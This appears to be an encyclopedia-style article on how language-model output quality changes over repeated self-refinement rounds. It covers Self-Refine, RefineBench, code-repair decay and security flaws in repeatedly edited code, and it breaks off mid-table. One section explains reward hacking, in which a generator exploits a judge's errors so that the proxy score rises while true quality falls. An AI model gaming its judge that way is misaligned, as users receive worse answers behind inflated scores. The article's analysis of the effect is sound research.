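# Diminishing and negative returns from repeated self-refinement in language models

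## What a refinement cycle is and how its results are measured

In self-refinement, a large language model criticises something it has written and then uses the criticism to rewrite it. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay the same throughout, and only the text in its prompt changes. One pass of criticism and rewriting is a round, and a user can run as many as they like. The first round or two often improve the text, but later rounds tend to add little, and some make it worse.

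In a refinement cycle, the model is both the generator, which writes and rewrites the answer, and the judge, which criticises it, often with a numerical score. Some set-ups use another model as the judge, such as a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. A judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect", such as a set of software tests, is called a verifier.

### The loop

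The usual historical starting point is *Self-Refine* (2023), which Aman Madaan, Niket Tandon and colleagues posted in March 2023. Their loop needs one model M and three kinds of instruction, for drafting, for criticising and for rewriting. With x for the user's request, y for a draft and f for a criticism, it runs:

- Draft: y₀ = M(x)
- Criticise: fₜ = M(x, yₜ)
- Rewrite: yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)
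- Go back to the criticism, or stop when the judge finds nothing left to fix or the rounds run out.

The prompt for each rewrite includes every draft and criticism so far. Madaan et al. included this history because earlier drafts show the model what to avoid, but it also makes the prompt longer each round, and the prompt contains more of the model's own writing.

*Self-Refine* uses the example of a user who wants a Python function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first draft, y₀, adds them in a loop. The criticism, f₀, is that the loop is slow for large n and that a formula gives the same total, so y₁ returns n(n+1)/2. Suppose the judge's criticism in a second round is that ordinary division in Python gives a decimal, 5050.0 instead of 5050 for n = 100, and that very large totals could lose digits. The next draft, y₂, uses whole-number division, and the function is now fast and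 correct. A third round would still prompt the judge for criticism, and the judge might well produce some, such as a suggestion for a clearer variable name or a mistaken complaint that the count should stop at n − 1. Acting on that complaint would change the total from 5050 to 4950.

### What Self-Refine measured

The paper tested the loop on seven tasks: reversing the sentiment of a review, writing dialogue responses, speeding up code, making code more readable, solving grade-school maths problems, inventing acronyms, and writing sentences that contain a given set of keywords (constrained generation). The main models were GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all since superseded. For three of the tasks, the paper reports scores after each round, averaged over the three models.

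| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimization | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Constrained generation | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

Every round improved scores on average, though the paper notes diminishing returns. Code optimization gained 5.0 points in the first round and 0.9 in each of the next two. Constrained generation gained 11.3, then 6.4, then 3.0. Sentiment reversal fits this pattern less well, because it gained slightly more in the second round (1.2 points) than in the first (1.0). Three rounds are too few to tell whether scores are levelling off or about to fall.

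On a conference poster for the same work, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues put these shrinking steps under the heading "Diminishing Gains" and compared the loop to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps to reduce error. These steps typically get smaller near a minimum. The analogy is limited because gradient descent computes its direction from a measured error, while the refinement loop has only the model's own feedback about what is wrong.

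The models' feedback on their own answers was poor in mathematics. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. According to the poster, the key problem is the difficulty of spotting mistakes, and the loop improved maths answers only when the feedback came from an oracle, a source with access to the right answer.

Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model with 13 billion parameters, got worse with refinement when asked to turn a glowing restaurant review into a very negative one. Its first attempt was fine ("The food was terrible, I hated it!!"). Two rounds later it had produced a warm recommendation of a Las Vegas hotel, and its own feedback was that no further changes were needed. The same appendix reports a maths test in which Vicuna wrote the drafts and ChatGPT criticised and rewrote them. Accuracy rose from 24.18%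 to 40.5%, but ChatGPT solved about 75% when working on its own drafts. Differences in prompting may explain part of the gap, but the result hints that a bad draft can limit how much a stronger model can improve it.

The scores are more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. For code optimization, the score is the percentage of programs the model sped up, which a computer can check. Sentiment, dialogue and acronyms have no such test, so the paper used GPT-4 to compare outputs and added a human comparison of 150 examples per task. The human judges preferred the refined version to the single-pass version by 75.00% to 21.43% for sentiment, 47.58% to 19.66% for dialogue and 44.59% to 12.16% for acronyms, and the rest were ties. The judges were the paper's own authors, but they did not know which method had produced which text. Because they compared only the final output with a single pass,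 their preferences show that refinement helped overall but not whether the third round did.

### Rounds and retraining cycles

"Self-improvement" also refers to a second procedure, whose passes researchers often call "rounds" or "iterations" too. In this retraining cycle, the model generates and judges answers much as before, but a training step then changes its weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the cycle into generation, verification and model update. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model answers each new prompt several times, scores its own answers from 0 to 5, and trains on pairs made of the best and worst answers. The updated model then begins the next cycle.

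*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) treats self-refinement and retraining as stages of one system, and describes feedback-based refinement as a copy of the training loop in which feedback changes the output instead of the parameters. The two differ in how long their effects last. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), refined outputs disappear when the episode ends, while the effects of training persist in the weights. A bad round of self-refinement therefore spoils one answer, but a bad retraining cycle can affect every later answer, as well as judgements in the next cycle if the same model is still the judge.

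The gains from both procedures are said to fade after two or three passes. Song and colleagues report roughly that figure for retraining, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar claim about textual refinement. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made most of its edits in the first few of ten rounds, though a text can stop changing without having improved.

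The similar counts for self-refinement and retraining are weak evidence of a single phenomenon with one cause. Self-refinement leaves the model's abilities fixed and changes the prompt, which accumulates drafts and criticisms. Retraining changes the range of answers the model is likely to give, and each answer can start from a clean prompt. An imperfect judge can damage both processes, but old drafts clutter the prompt only in self-refinement, and only retraining can make errors a lasting part of the model's behavior.

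### Proxy score and true quality

A refinement loop needs a way to tell which answers are better. True quality is how well an answer meets what the user wants, such as a correct solution, a faster program, or an essay that a reader finds good. The loop usually can't measure true quality while it runs, so it uses a proxy score, which is a judge's rating. In the simplest case, the judge is a model prompted to rate the answer from 1 to 10.

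*Self-Refine* includes a small example of a proxy score. The model invented acronyms for titles and rated each one on several criteria, such as ease of pronunciation and relation to the title. For one title, the totals over successive attempts were 11, 17, 12 and 17. An improvement on one criterion had come with a decline on another. The paper's method is to keep the scores and choose a good attempt from anywhere in the sequence, which is sensible if the scores are right. But the model was rating its own acronyms, so the fall from 17 to 12 might reflect a worse acronym or an error in one of the two ratings.

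A little arithmetic shows why a loop that reports only its own score cannot settle whether it helps. Write the score s of a draft as its true quality q plus the judge's error e. Then the change in score over one round is

sₜ₊₁ − sₜ = (qₜ₊₁ − qₜ) + (eₜ₊₁ − eₜ).

If a judge scores every draft two points too high, the change in score between drafts is still accurate because the error cancels out. The change becomes misleading when the judge's error differs between drafts. If the score rises from 6 to 8, the draft may be two points better, or it may be no better but contain more of whatever the judge overrates, such as length or a confident tone. It may even be a point worse, with the judge's error up by three. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measurement using known answers, software tests, or human raters who did not take part in the loop.

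Revising an output to raise a judge's score can make the judge overestimate its quality, because the score rises whether or not the added points are deserved. Reward hacking occurs when the generator's output exploits the judge's mistakes, so that the proxy score rises while true quality stays flat or falls. People used to associate it with training, but Pan, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that it requires only optimization against an imperfect proxy for what users want, which self-refinement does without changing the model's weights.

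A closely related term, reward overoptimization, describes a pattern in which true quality first rises with the proxy score, then peaks and falls as optimization continues. To study this pattern at lower cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. The "true" quality in such an experiment is also a model's output, so it is worth checking how a study measures it.

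### Returns, repeated attempts and distance

If q measures true quality, the return of round t is q(yₜ) − q(yₜ₋₁). A diminishing return is smaller than the previous round's return, but may still be worth having. A negative return means the user would have been better off with the previous draft. Most published figures are averages over many questions, which can hide changes in individual answers. If a model has 70 of 100 answers right, and a round corrects six wrong answers but spoils six right ones, the average return is zero even though twelve answers have changed.

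Extra rounds also cost computing time, which the user could have spent on fresh attempts. The standard measure for fresh attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct; pass@1 is the chance for a single attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts at a problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

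pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A benchmark reports the average over its problems.

Two features of pass@k matter for comparisons with self-refinement. The formula assumes independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, but in self-refinement the model sees its earlier drafts when it writes the next one, so four drafts from a loop are not equivalent to four independent samples. Pass@k also gives credit if any attempt is right, whereas a user of self-refinement normally receives the last draft. *Self-Refine* made a related check with ChatGPT. It generated four first drafts without feedback and asked human judges to compare the refined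 output with all four, and the judges still preferred the refined output. This is better evidence than a comparison with a single draft because it gives the simpler method several attempts as well.

Repeated cycles can also cause distribution shift, in which a model or a judge receives inputs unlike those on which it was trained or found accurate. A judge that rates ordinary first drafts accurately may be unreliable on a sixth rewrite shaped by five rounds of its own advice. If the cycles involve retraining, the training data can shift too, as the model's own answers replace text written by people.

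Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the sum, over all possible outputs, of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P gives more probability to outputs that were unlikely under Q. If a model used to choose between two phrasings equally often and now picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence of new from old is about 0.37 in natural-log units. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on direction, and the divergence of old from new is about 0.51. Gao and colleagues use it to track how far optimization has taken a model from its starting point. It does not measure quality, since a model can move a long way without getting better or worse. Self-refinement does not change the model's weights, but the distribution of answers users receive after three rounds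 can still differ from that of the first drafts, and in principle the same formula can measure the difference.

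## How output quality changes from round to round

*Self-Refine* reported scores for three rounds, but later experiments ran for four to eleven rounds and scored every version of the answer. Most of these experiments combine criticism and rewriting in one step. The model receives its last answer with an instruction such as "improve it" and returns a new version. Each step is a round, and the first draft comes before round 1.

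### Exam problems and checklists

RefineBench (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields. The problems come from sources such as Korean university essay exams, the California bar exam and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many disciplines. Mathematics makes up 32% of the problems, humanities and social science 19%, and law 14%.

Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about what a good answer contains, and GPT-4.1 applies the checklist to every version of an answer. Six specialists with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate. Their review supports the choice of questions but doesn't test how accurately GPT-4.1 answers them. The main score is the percentage of problems on which an answer meets every item, so an answer that improves from six items out of ten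 to nine doesn't raise the score.

In the self-refinement mode, 34 models each wrote a first draft and then had up to four rounds to improve it without feedback. They could stop whenever they judged the answer finished. The table gives scores for six of the models, followed by averages of the published scores for two groups. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

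| Model | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 32B) | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Average of 11 commercial reasoning models | 19.5 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
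| Average of the other 23 models | 9.5 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

Most of the change, whether gain or loss, came in round 1. The commercial reasoning models gained about one point in that round, 0.3 in the next, and then nothing. The other models lost 0.6 points in round 1 and did not regain them in later rounds. By round 4, 20 of the 34 models scored below their first drafts. The changes were small, with the largest gain 2.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the largest loss 2.5, for the version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen 32B. One point is ten problems, so DeepSeek-R1's apparent peak in round 2 reflects a difference of seven problems.

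On average, the models stopped revising at their third or fourth version, although even the best still failed more than two-thirds of the problems. This early stopping may explain some of the plateaus. Claude Opus 4.1's score, for example, did not change after round 1. Models that kept revising for longer tended to score lower, but this is a comparison between different models, and weaker ones may just be slower to stop. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a larger reasoning budget raised its scores but did not make them improve faster from round to round.

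The results also varied by field. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both improved little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench overall but improved substantially on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

RefineBench also has a guided mode, in which the model is told after each version which checklist items it failed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 81.7 in a single round, and to 94.3, 97.2 and 98.4 in the next three. GPT-5 reached 79.0, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 30.1. The gains shrank here too, but Claude had few problems left to fix after round 2, so diminishing returns alone do not show that a loop has gone wrong. The guided scores are closer to an upper limit than to what most users could expect, because the feedback comes from the same checklist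 that determines the score.

In another test, Lee and colleagues gave models the whole checklist without suggesting how to revise. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5 to 70.7 in round 1 and reached 75.8 by round 4. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4.7 to 45.0, peaked at 49.5 in round 2, and ended at 48.2. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they corrected those and made much less progress on the rest. This suggests that in the unguided mode, the models didn't make many of the improvements they were able to make.

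### Ideas, code and mathematics over eleven rounds

Four rounds may be too few to show a later decline or recovery. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran eleven rounds after the first draft, on 50 tasks in each of three areas: inventing scientific ideas, writing data-science code, and solving olympiad-level mathematics problems. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal, such as faster code or a more practical idea.

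After the first draft, the prompt contained only the model's latest version and the instruction, which matters for all the results. It left out the original task and the older drafts that *Self-Refine* keeps.

#### Code

Code fared worst. First drafts from Claude and GPT-OSS-20B passed the most tests, with Claude's passing 90% in the condition where later prompts asked for faster code. Both models' pass rates then dropped quickly, often to almost zero by round 3. GPT-3.5 and Llama started lower and also declined. The programs also got longer, and under vague instructions Claude's grew to more than 40 times their original length and GPT-OSS-20B's to about 34 times.

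Part of this collapse probably happened because the prompt left out the original request. Without it, the model may rename a variable or change an output format that the tests depend on, so a program with sound logic fails. The drop might be much smaller if the request stays in the prompt.

Tests can also miss a decline. In one series, Llama was repeatedly told to make a plotting program better. Ten of the twelve versions passed, and the two failures came from an undefined name and an unclosed string. But in the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, lowered its rating of how well the code's complexity suited the problem from 7 to 2 out of 10. The program still worked, but the judge rated it as far too elaborate for a simple job.

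Asking for a specific quality could protect it. GPT-OSS-20B's readability rating rose from 8.64 to 9.10 when the model was asked for readable code. But asking Claude for speed lowered its rating for suitable complexity from 9.34 to 2.44.

#### Mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the eleven rounds and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Most of the newly correct solutions appeared in rounds 7 to 11. The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Llama ended at about 82% when told to elaborate on each step, 44% when told to "make it better", 34% when told to "improve it", and no more than 22% when told to try a different method. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B reached 76% and 74% when told to elaborate.

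These late gains are the study's strongest evidence for running many rounds, but they need checking. A Gemini model graded all twelve versions of a solution together and was given the correct answer. It would be surprising if an 8-billion-parameter model could go from 7% to 82% on olympiad problems just by writing longer explanations, and grading errors could account for some of the rise.

Solutions could also become wrong again after being corrected. The correct answer to one problem was that a property holds for every whole number n from 14 upwards. With the instruction "improve it", Claude put the threshold at 15 in its first draft and round 1, at 14 in rounds 2 to 5, and at 15 again from round 6 to the end.

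#### Ideas

For ideas, the effect of repeated refinement depended on which quality was being judged. Asked for an idea about ocean currents, Claude first proposed swarms of small sensors that would harvest energy and map the currents. Gemini rated this 6 out of 10 for originality and 5 for feasibility. After repeated instructions to be more novel and surprising, Claude proposed engineered plankton (8 and 2), then quantum-entangled organisms forming an ocean-sized mind (9 and 1). By round 11, Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography, still rated 9 and 1. Originality had plateaued by round 2, and the idea was no longer scientific. Instructions to be more practical worked much better for Claude, whose ideas earned near-perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by round 7.

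By the last round of the novelty condition, Llama's answers were over 16 times as long as its first drafts, but only about 8% of their two- and three-word phrases were new, compared with 84% for Claude.

### Open-ended and multiple-choice answers

The form of an answer can affect how its quality changes from round to round, even when the question stays the same. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested six models, ranging from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used two sets of questions, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice form. TinyTruthfulQA has factual questions that invite common misconceptions, and the questions in DisambiguationQA are about whom a pronoun refers to. Each model reviewed its earlier answers over five rounds, under three styles of prompt.

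Rahmani and colleagues say that open-ended answers improve quickly for a round or two and then level off or decline, while multiple-choice answers improve slowly and steadily. Their accuracy figures support only part of this. The table shows those figures as percentages, averaged over all six models and all three prompts.

| Questions and format | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
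|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTruthfulQA, open-ended | 73.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| TinyTruthfulQA, multiple choice | 57.0 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| DisambiguationQA, open-ended | 21.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| DisambiguationQA, multiple choice | 36.3 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 36.1 |

On the factual questions, average open-ended accuracy fell in round 1 and then barely changed. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by 2.5 points in round 1 and by another 1.6 over the next four rounds, a clear case of diminishing returns. Neither format changed much on the pronoun questions. The formats used different marking methods, so changes within a row are more informative than gaps between rows.

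Some individual models' scores changed more than the averages. With the plainest prompt, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81.1% to 68.4% on the open-ended factual questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, when told to think step by step, rose from 83.2% to 90.5% in two rounds and finished at 88.4%. The two question sets contain only about 95 and 120 questions, judging by the size of the gaps between possible scores, so a few answers can change one model's score by several points.

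Answers to the same question can change differently in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Asked which church all Mexicans belong to, Llama-3.1-8B first gave the open-ended answer of the Roman Catholic Church, qualified it several times, and changed it to "None", which is correct, in round 3. In the multiple-choice version, it switched from one wrong option to another in round 1, kept that choice through round 4, and picked the right option only in round 5.

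An older experiment found much steeper falls. Wang and Li (2023), in *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models*, ran two rounds of *Self-Refine* with three models that were weak even then. On a set of reasoning tasks, Flan-T5's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 16.1% in round 1, then rose slightly to 17.4% in round 2. LLaMA 7B's fell from 26.1% to 11.6% and then to 9.8%. Most of the decline on these tasks came in the first round, although it is sometimes described as a decline after two rounds. But GPT-NeoX improved on questions about social bias, from 26.0% to 34.4%, before slipping to 32.4%.

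Wang and Li found that the models could rarely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and kept revising the correct ones. In one example, Flan-T5's feedback only copied part of the question. The average losses in the 2025 tests of question answering are far smaller, though Qwen2.5-3B's 13-point drop shows that self-refinement can still substantially lower a small model's performance.

### Repairing code against tests

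Code repair usually has a verifier. The system runs the model's program, gives the model any error messages or failed tests, and asks for a new version. It stops when the program passes or reaches the round limit. Because the loop doesn't revise programs that pass, its success rate can level off but can hardly fall.

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) measured up to ten repair rounds in six set-ups, using Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The tasks were writing code, writing tests, and translating programs between languages. The table gives the percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous round, averaged over the three models. A rise from 10% to 20% of tasks completed would count as 100.

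| Set-up | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chat (writing tests) | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| CASCADE (writing tests) | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| INTERVENOR (writing code) | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
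| LDB (translating code) | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds in every case, and improvements were close to zero soon after rounds 5 to 7. The figure for OpenCodeInterpreter without tests is very large because the starting point was very low. The model first got information about what the tests required from the round 1 feedback, while the other version's first prompt already included it.

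The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. On the translation task, Qwen3.5 began near 30% and Gemma-4 near 85%, yet both levelled off at about the same point. Kiecker and colleagues ran many configurations only once and used low-cost models, so the general shape is more reliable than any single figure. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen and Gemini models all gained most in the first repair round.

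Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a formula to this decline. They gave 18 models a first attempt and five repair rounds on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and modelled the effectiveness of round t as

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt).

E₀ is the share of problems the first draft solves, and λ is the decay rate. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ rounds, or about every 0.9 rounds for Microsoft's Phi-4 (λ = 0.768). The curve fitted very well for 13 of the models and poorly for three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything within about two attempts, which left too little data to fit.

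Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. Accuracy rose throughout, even as this capability declined. Phi-4 solved 137 problems in its first draft, leaving 27 unsolved. If E(t) is the share of the remaining problems that a round solves, the formula predicts about ten or eleven repairs in round 1, three in round 2, and two more over the next three rounds. This total is close to the 16 problems that Phi-4 did repair, which raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 93.3%.

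"Capability" is also a questionable label for what declines. The model tends to fix the easiest problems first, so even if its skill stayed the same, it would repair a smaller share of the problems that remained. And E₀ measures first drafts on all 164 problems, while every later value covers only the problems those drafts got wrong.

The remaining problems are harder, but that probably doesn't fully explain why later attempts fix fewer of them. Adnan and Kuhn also tried clearing the conversation partway through and starting again from the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. With a restart, Llama-3.1-8B solved 82.3% of the problems instead of 72.6%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 92.1% instead of 84.1%. All nine models compared did better with at least one of two restart times, although two did slightly worse with the earlier one.

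### Security flaws in repeatedly edited code

A developer who keeps asking for improvements to working code has no failing test to fix, and so no clear point at which to stop. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) simulated this with GPT-4o in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*. They began with ten C and Java programs in which scanning tools and expert reviewers had found no security flaws. GPT-4o edited each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human changes in between, and the researchers checked every version with scanners and by hand.

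The average program had 2.1 flaws in the first round, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Because the programs started with no known flaws, any initial change in the count had to be an increase, but that does not explain why it kept rising afterwards.

Requests for new features produced 158 flaws in total, requests for efficiency 124, vague requests to make the code better 67, and requests for better security 38. New features mean more code, and more complex code tended to have more flaws. Even requests for better security introduced flaws, often through misuse of cryptographic libraries. In one efficiency series, GPT-4o removed a bounds check from a memory-allocation function in round 1. By round 7, it had written its own memory pool, which could use memory that the program had already released.

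In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform decline. They ran 96 series of ten edits with GPT-4o, and 43.7% ended with more flaws than they started with. When the instructions explicitly asked for stronger security, 28.6% still got worse. The researchers saw similar declines in other models.

Rejecting any edit in which a scanner found new flaws raised the share of cases with hidden damage, such as a deleted validation check, from 12.5% to 20.8%. Scanners look for known patterns of bad code and can easily miss the absence of protective code, so a count based on scanning alone may understate how much protection an edited program has lost.

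### Where quality peaks

The table below covers the main patterns by task. Where the last round tested has the highest score, the true peak may lie later.

| Task and set-up | Effect of round 1 | Highest point | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed exam problems, commercial reasoning models | Gain of about 1 point | Round 2 | Plateau |
| Mixed exam problems, other models | Loss of about 0.6 points | First draft | Plateau just below the first draft |
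| Mixed exam problems with guided feedback | Very large gain for most models | Round 4, the last tested | No fall; gains shrink |
| Ideas, with instructions to be novel (ocean-currents example) | Originality rises, feasibility drops | Round 2 for originality, first draft for feasibility | Originality levels off; feasibility stays at its lowest score |
| Code rewritten without the task in view | Pass rate starts to fall | First draft for the stronger models | Real fall, though the set-up may exaggerate it |
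| Olympiad mathematics, with instructions to elaborate | Most gains come later | Round 11, the last tested | No overall fall |
| Factual questions, open-ended | Loss of about 2 points | First answer | Plateau |
| Factual questions, multiple choice | Gain of 2.5 points | Round 5, the last tested | No fall; gains shrink |
| Pronoun questions, either format | Change of 1 point or less | No clear peak | Flat |
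| Code repair that stops when tests pass | Usually the largest gain | Most of the gain by round 3 or 4 | Plateau |
| Security of working code under repeated edits | New flaws appear | Original program | Average number of flaws keeps rising through round 10 |

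## How revision turns right answers into wrong ones

A round of self-refinement can correct wrong answers and also change right answers to wrong ones. Counting these two kinds of change separately helps explain why gains shrink from round to round, and why the same instruction can help one model and harm another.

### Repairs, losses and the limit

Two rates describe what a round does to a set of answers. The confidence level (CL) is the probability that a correct answer is still correct after the round. The critique score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced both measures, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, used them to predict accuracy over many rounds. If Acc(t) is the accuracy after round t, then

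Acc(t) = CL · Acc(t−1) + CS · (1 − Acc(t−1)).

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stayed right, and the second is the share that the round repaired. Subtracting Acc(t−1) from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

Acc(t) − Acc(t−1) = (1 − Acc(t−1)) · CS − Acc(t−1) · (1 − CL).

A round therefore helps only while the repairs, (1 − Acc) · CS, exceed the losses, Acc · (1 − CL). As accuracy rises, there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil, so the gain shrinks even if the model revises just as well as before. The two sides balance when accuracy reaches

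Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

To see how quickly accuracy gets there, let α = CL − CS and write the recurrence as Acc(t) = α · Acc(t−1) + CS. At the balance point, Upp = α · Upp + CS. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each round multiplies the distance from Upp by α, so

Acc(t) = Upp − αᵗ · (Upp − Acc(0)).

A model is usually more likely to finish with a right answer if it starts with one, so α is usually between 0 and 1. One round closes 80% of the remaining distance when α is 0.2, but only 10% when α is 0.9.

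Suppose CL is 0.9 and CS is 0.2. The limit is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.667, and α is 0.7.

| First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.61 | 0.667 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.667 |

If 50 of 100 answers are right at the start, the first round of revision corrects ten and spoils five, raising accuracy to 55%. If 80 are right, the same reviser corrects four and spoils eight, lowering accuracy to 76%. Yang and colleagues call Upp an upper bound, but if a model starts above Upp, its accuracy falls to that level.

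The more accurate a model's first answers are, the fewer right answers a revision round can spoil before accuracy falls. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that for a round to raise accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects (CS) must exceed Acc/(1 − Acc) times the share of right answers it spoils. That multiplier is 3 when initial accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

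*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports this effect in two Llama models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, raising its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 and spoiled 159, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers, but the larger one spoiled 5.4% of its right answers and the smaller one 19.1%. At these rates, the limit at which repaired and spoiled answers balance is about 65% accuracy for the smaller model and 87% for the larger, which lost accuracy because it started above that limit.

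The tasks differ, so these results don't directly compare the two models. A first score of 17.4% is also low for Llama-3.1-8B on such easy problems. Some of its corrections may have come from a second chance to finish or format an answer rather than from finding a mistake.

### Tests of the theory

Yang and colleagues tested their formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets in areas such as maths, code and general knowledge. They measured the starting accuracy, CL and CS from a single round, used these to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the results of five actual rounds. The curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it.

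They also varied Llama3-8B's starting accuracy by planting right or wrong first answers. Accuracy ended up at the same value from all six starting levels, which ranged from 0% to 100%. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt on GSM8K, accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point. They attribute this to the poor prompt, which they say upsets the balance between CL and CS.

Yang and colleagues used eight models and eight datasets, but ran only some of the 64 possible pairs because of the cost, and they judged the fit by comparing plots. Llama3-8B is the only model for which they checked that CL and CS stay constant. Their prompts included only the latest answer, not earlier drafts. In loops that keep every draft, the wrong ones could make the rates worse over time.

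Constant rates are a stronger assumption for a dataset than for one question. If the prompt contains only the question and the last answer, the chance of correcting a wrong answer to a given question should depend little on the round number. But a dataset's CS averages this chance over the questions currently answered wrong, and that group changes every round.

In *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often GPT-3.5's answers on GSM8K changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right over four rounds. The model started at 78.3% accuracy. The table gives changes as percentages of all problems, with CL and CS calculated from them.

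| Round | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy afterwards | CL | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 76.3 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
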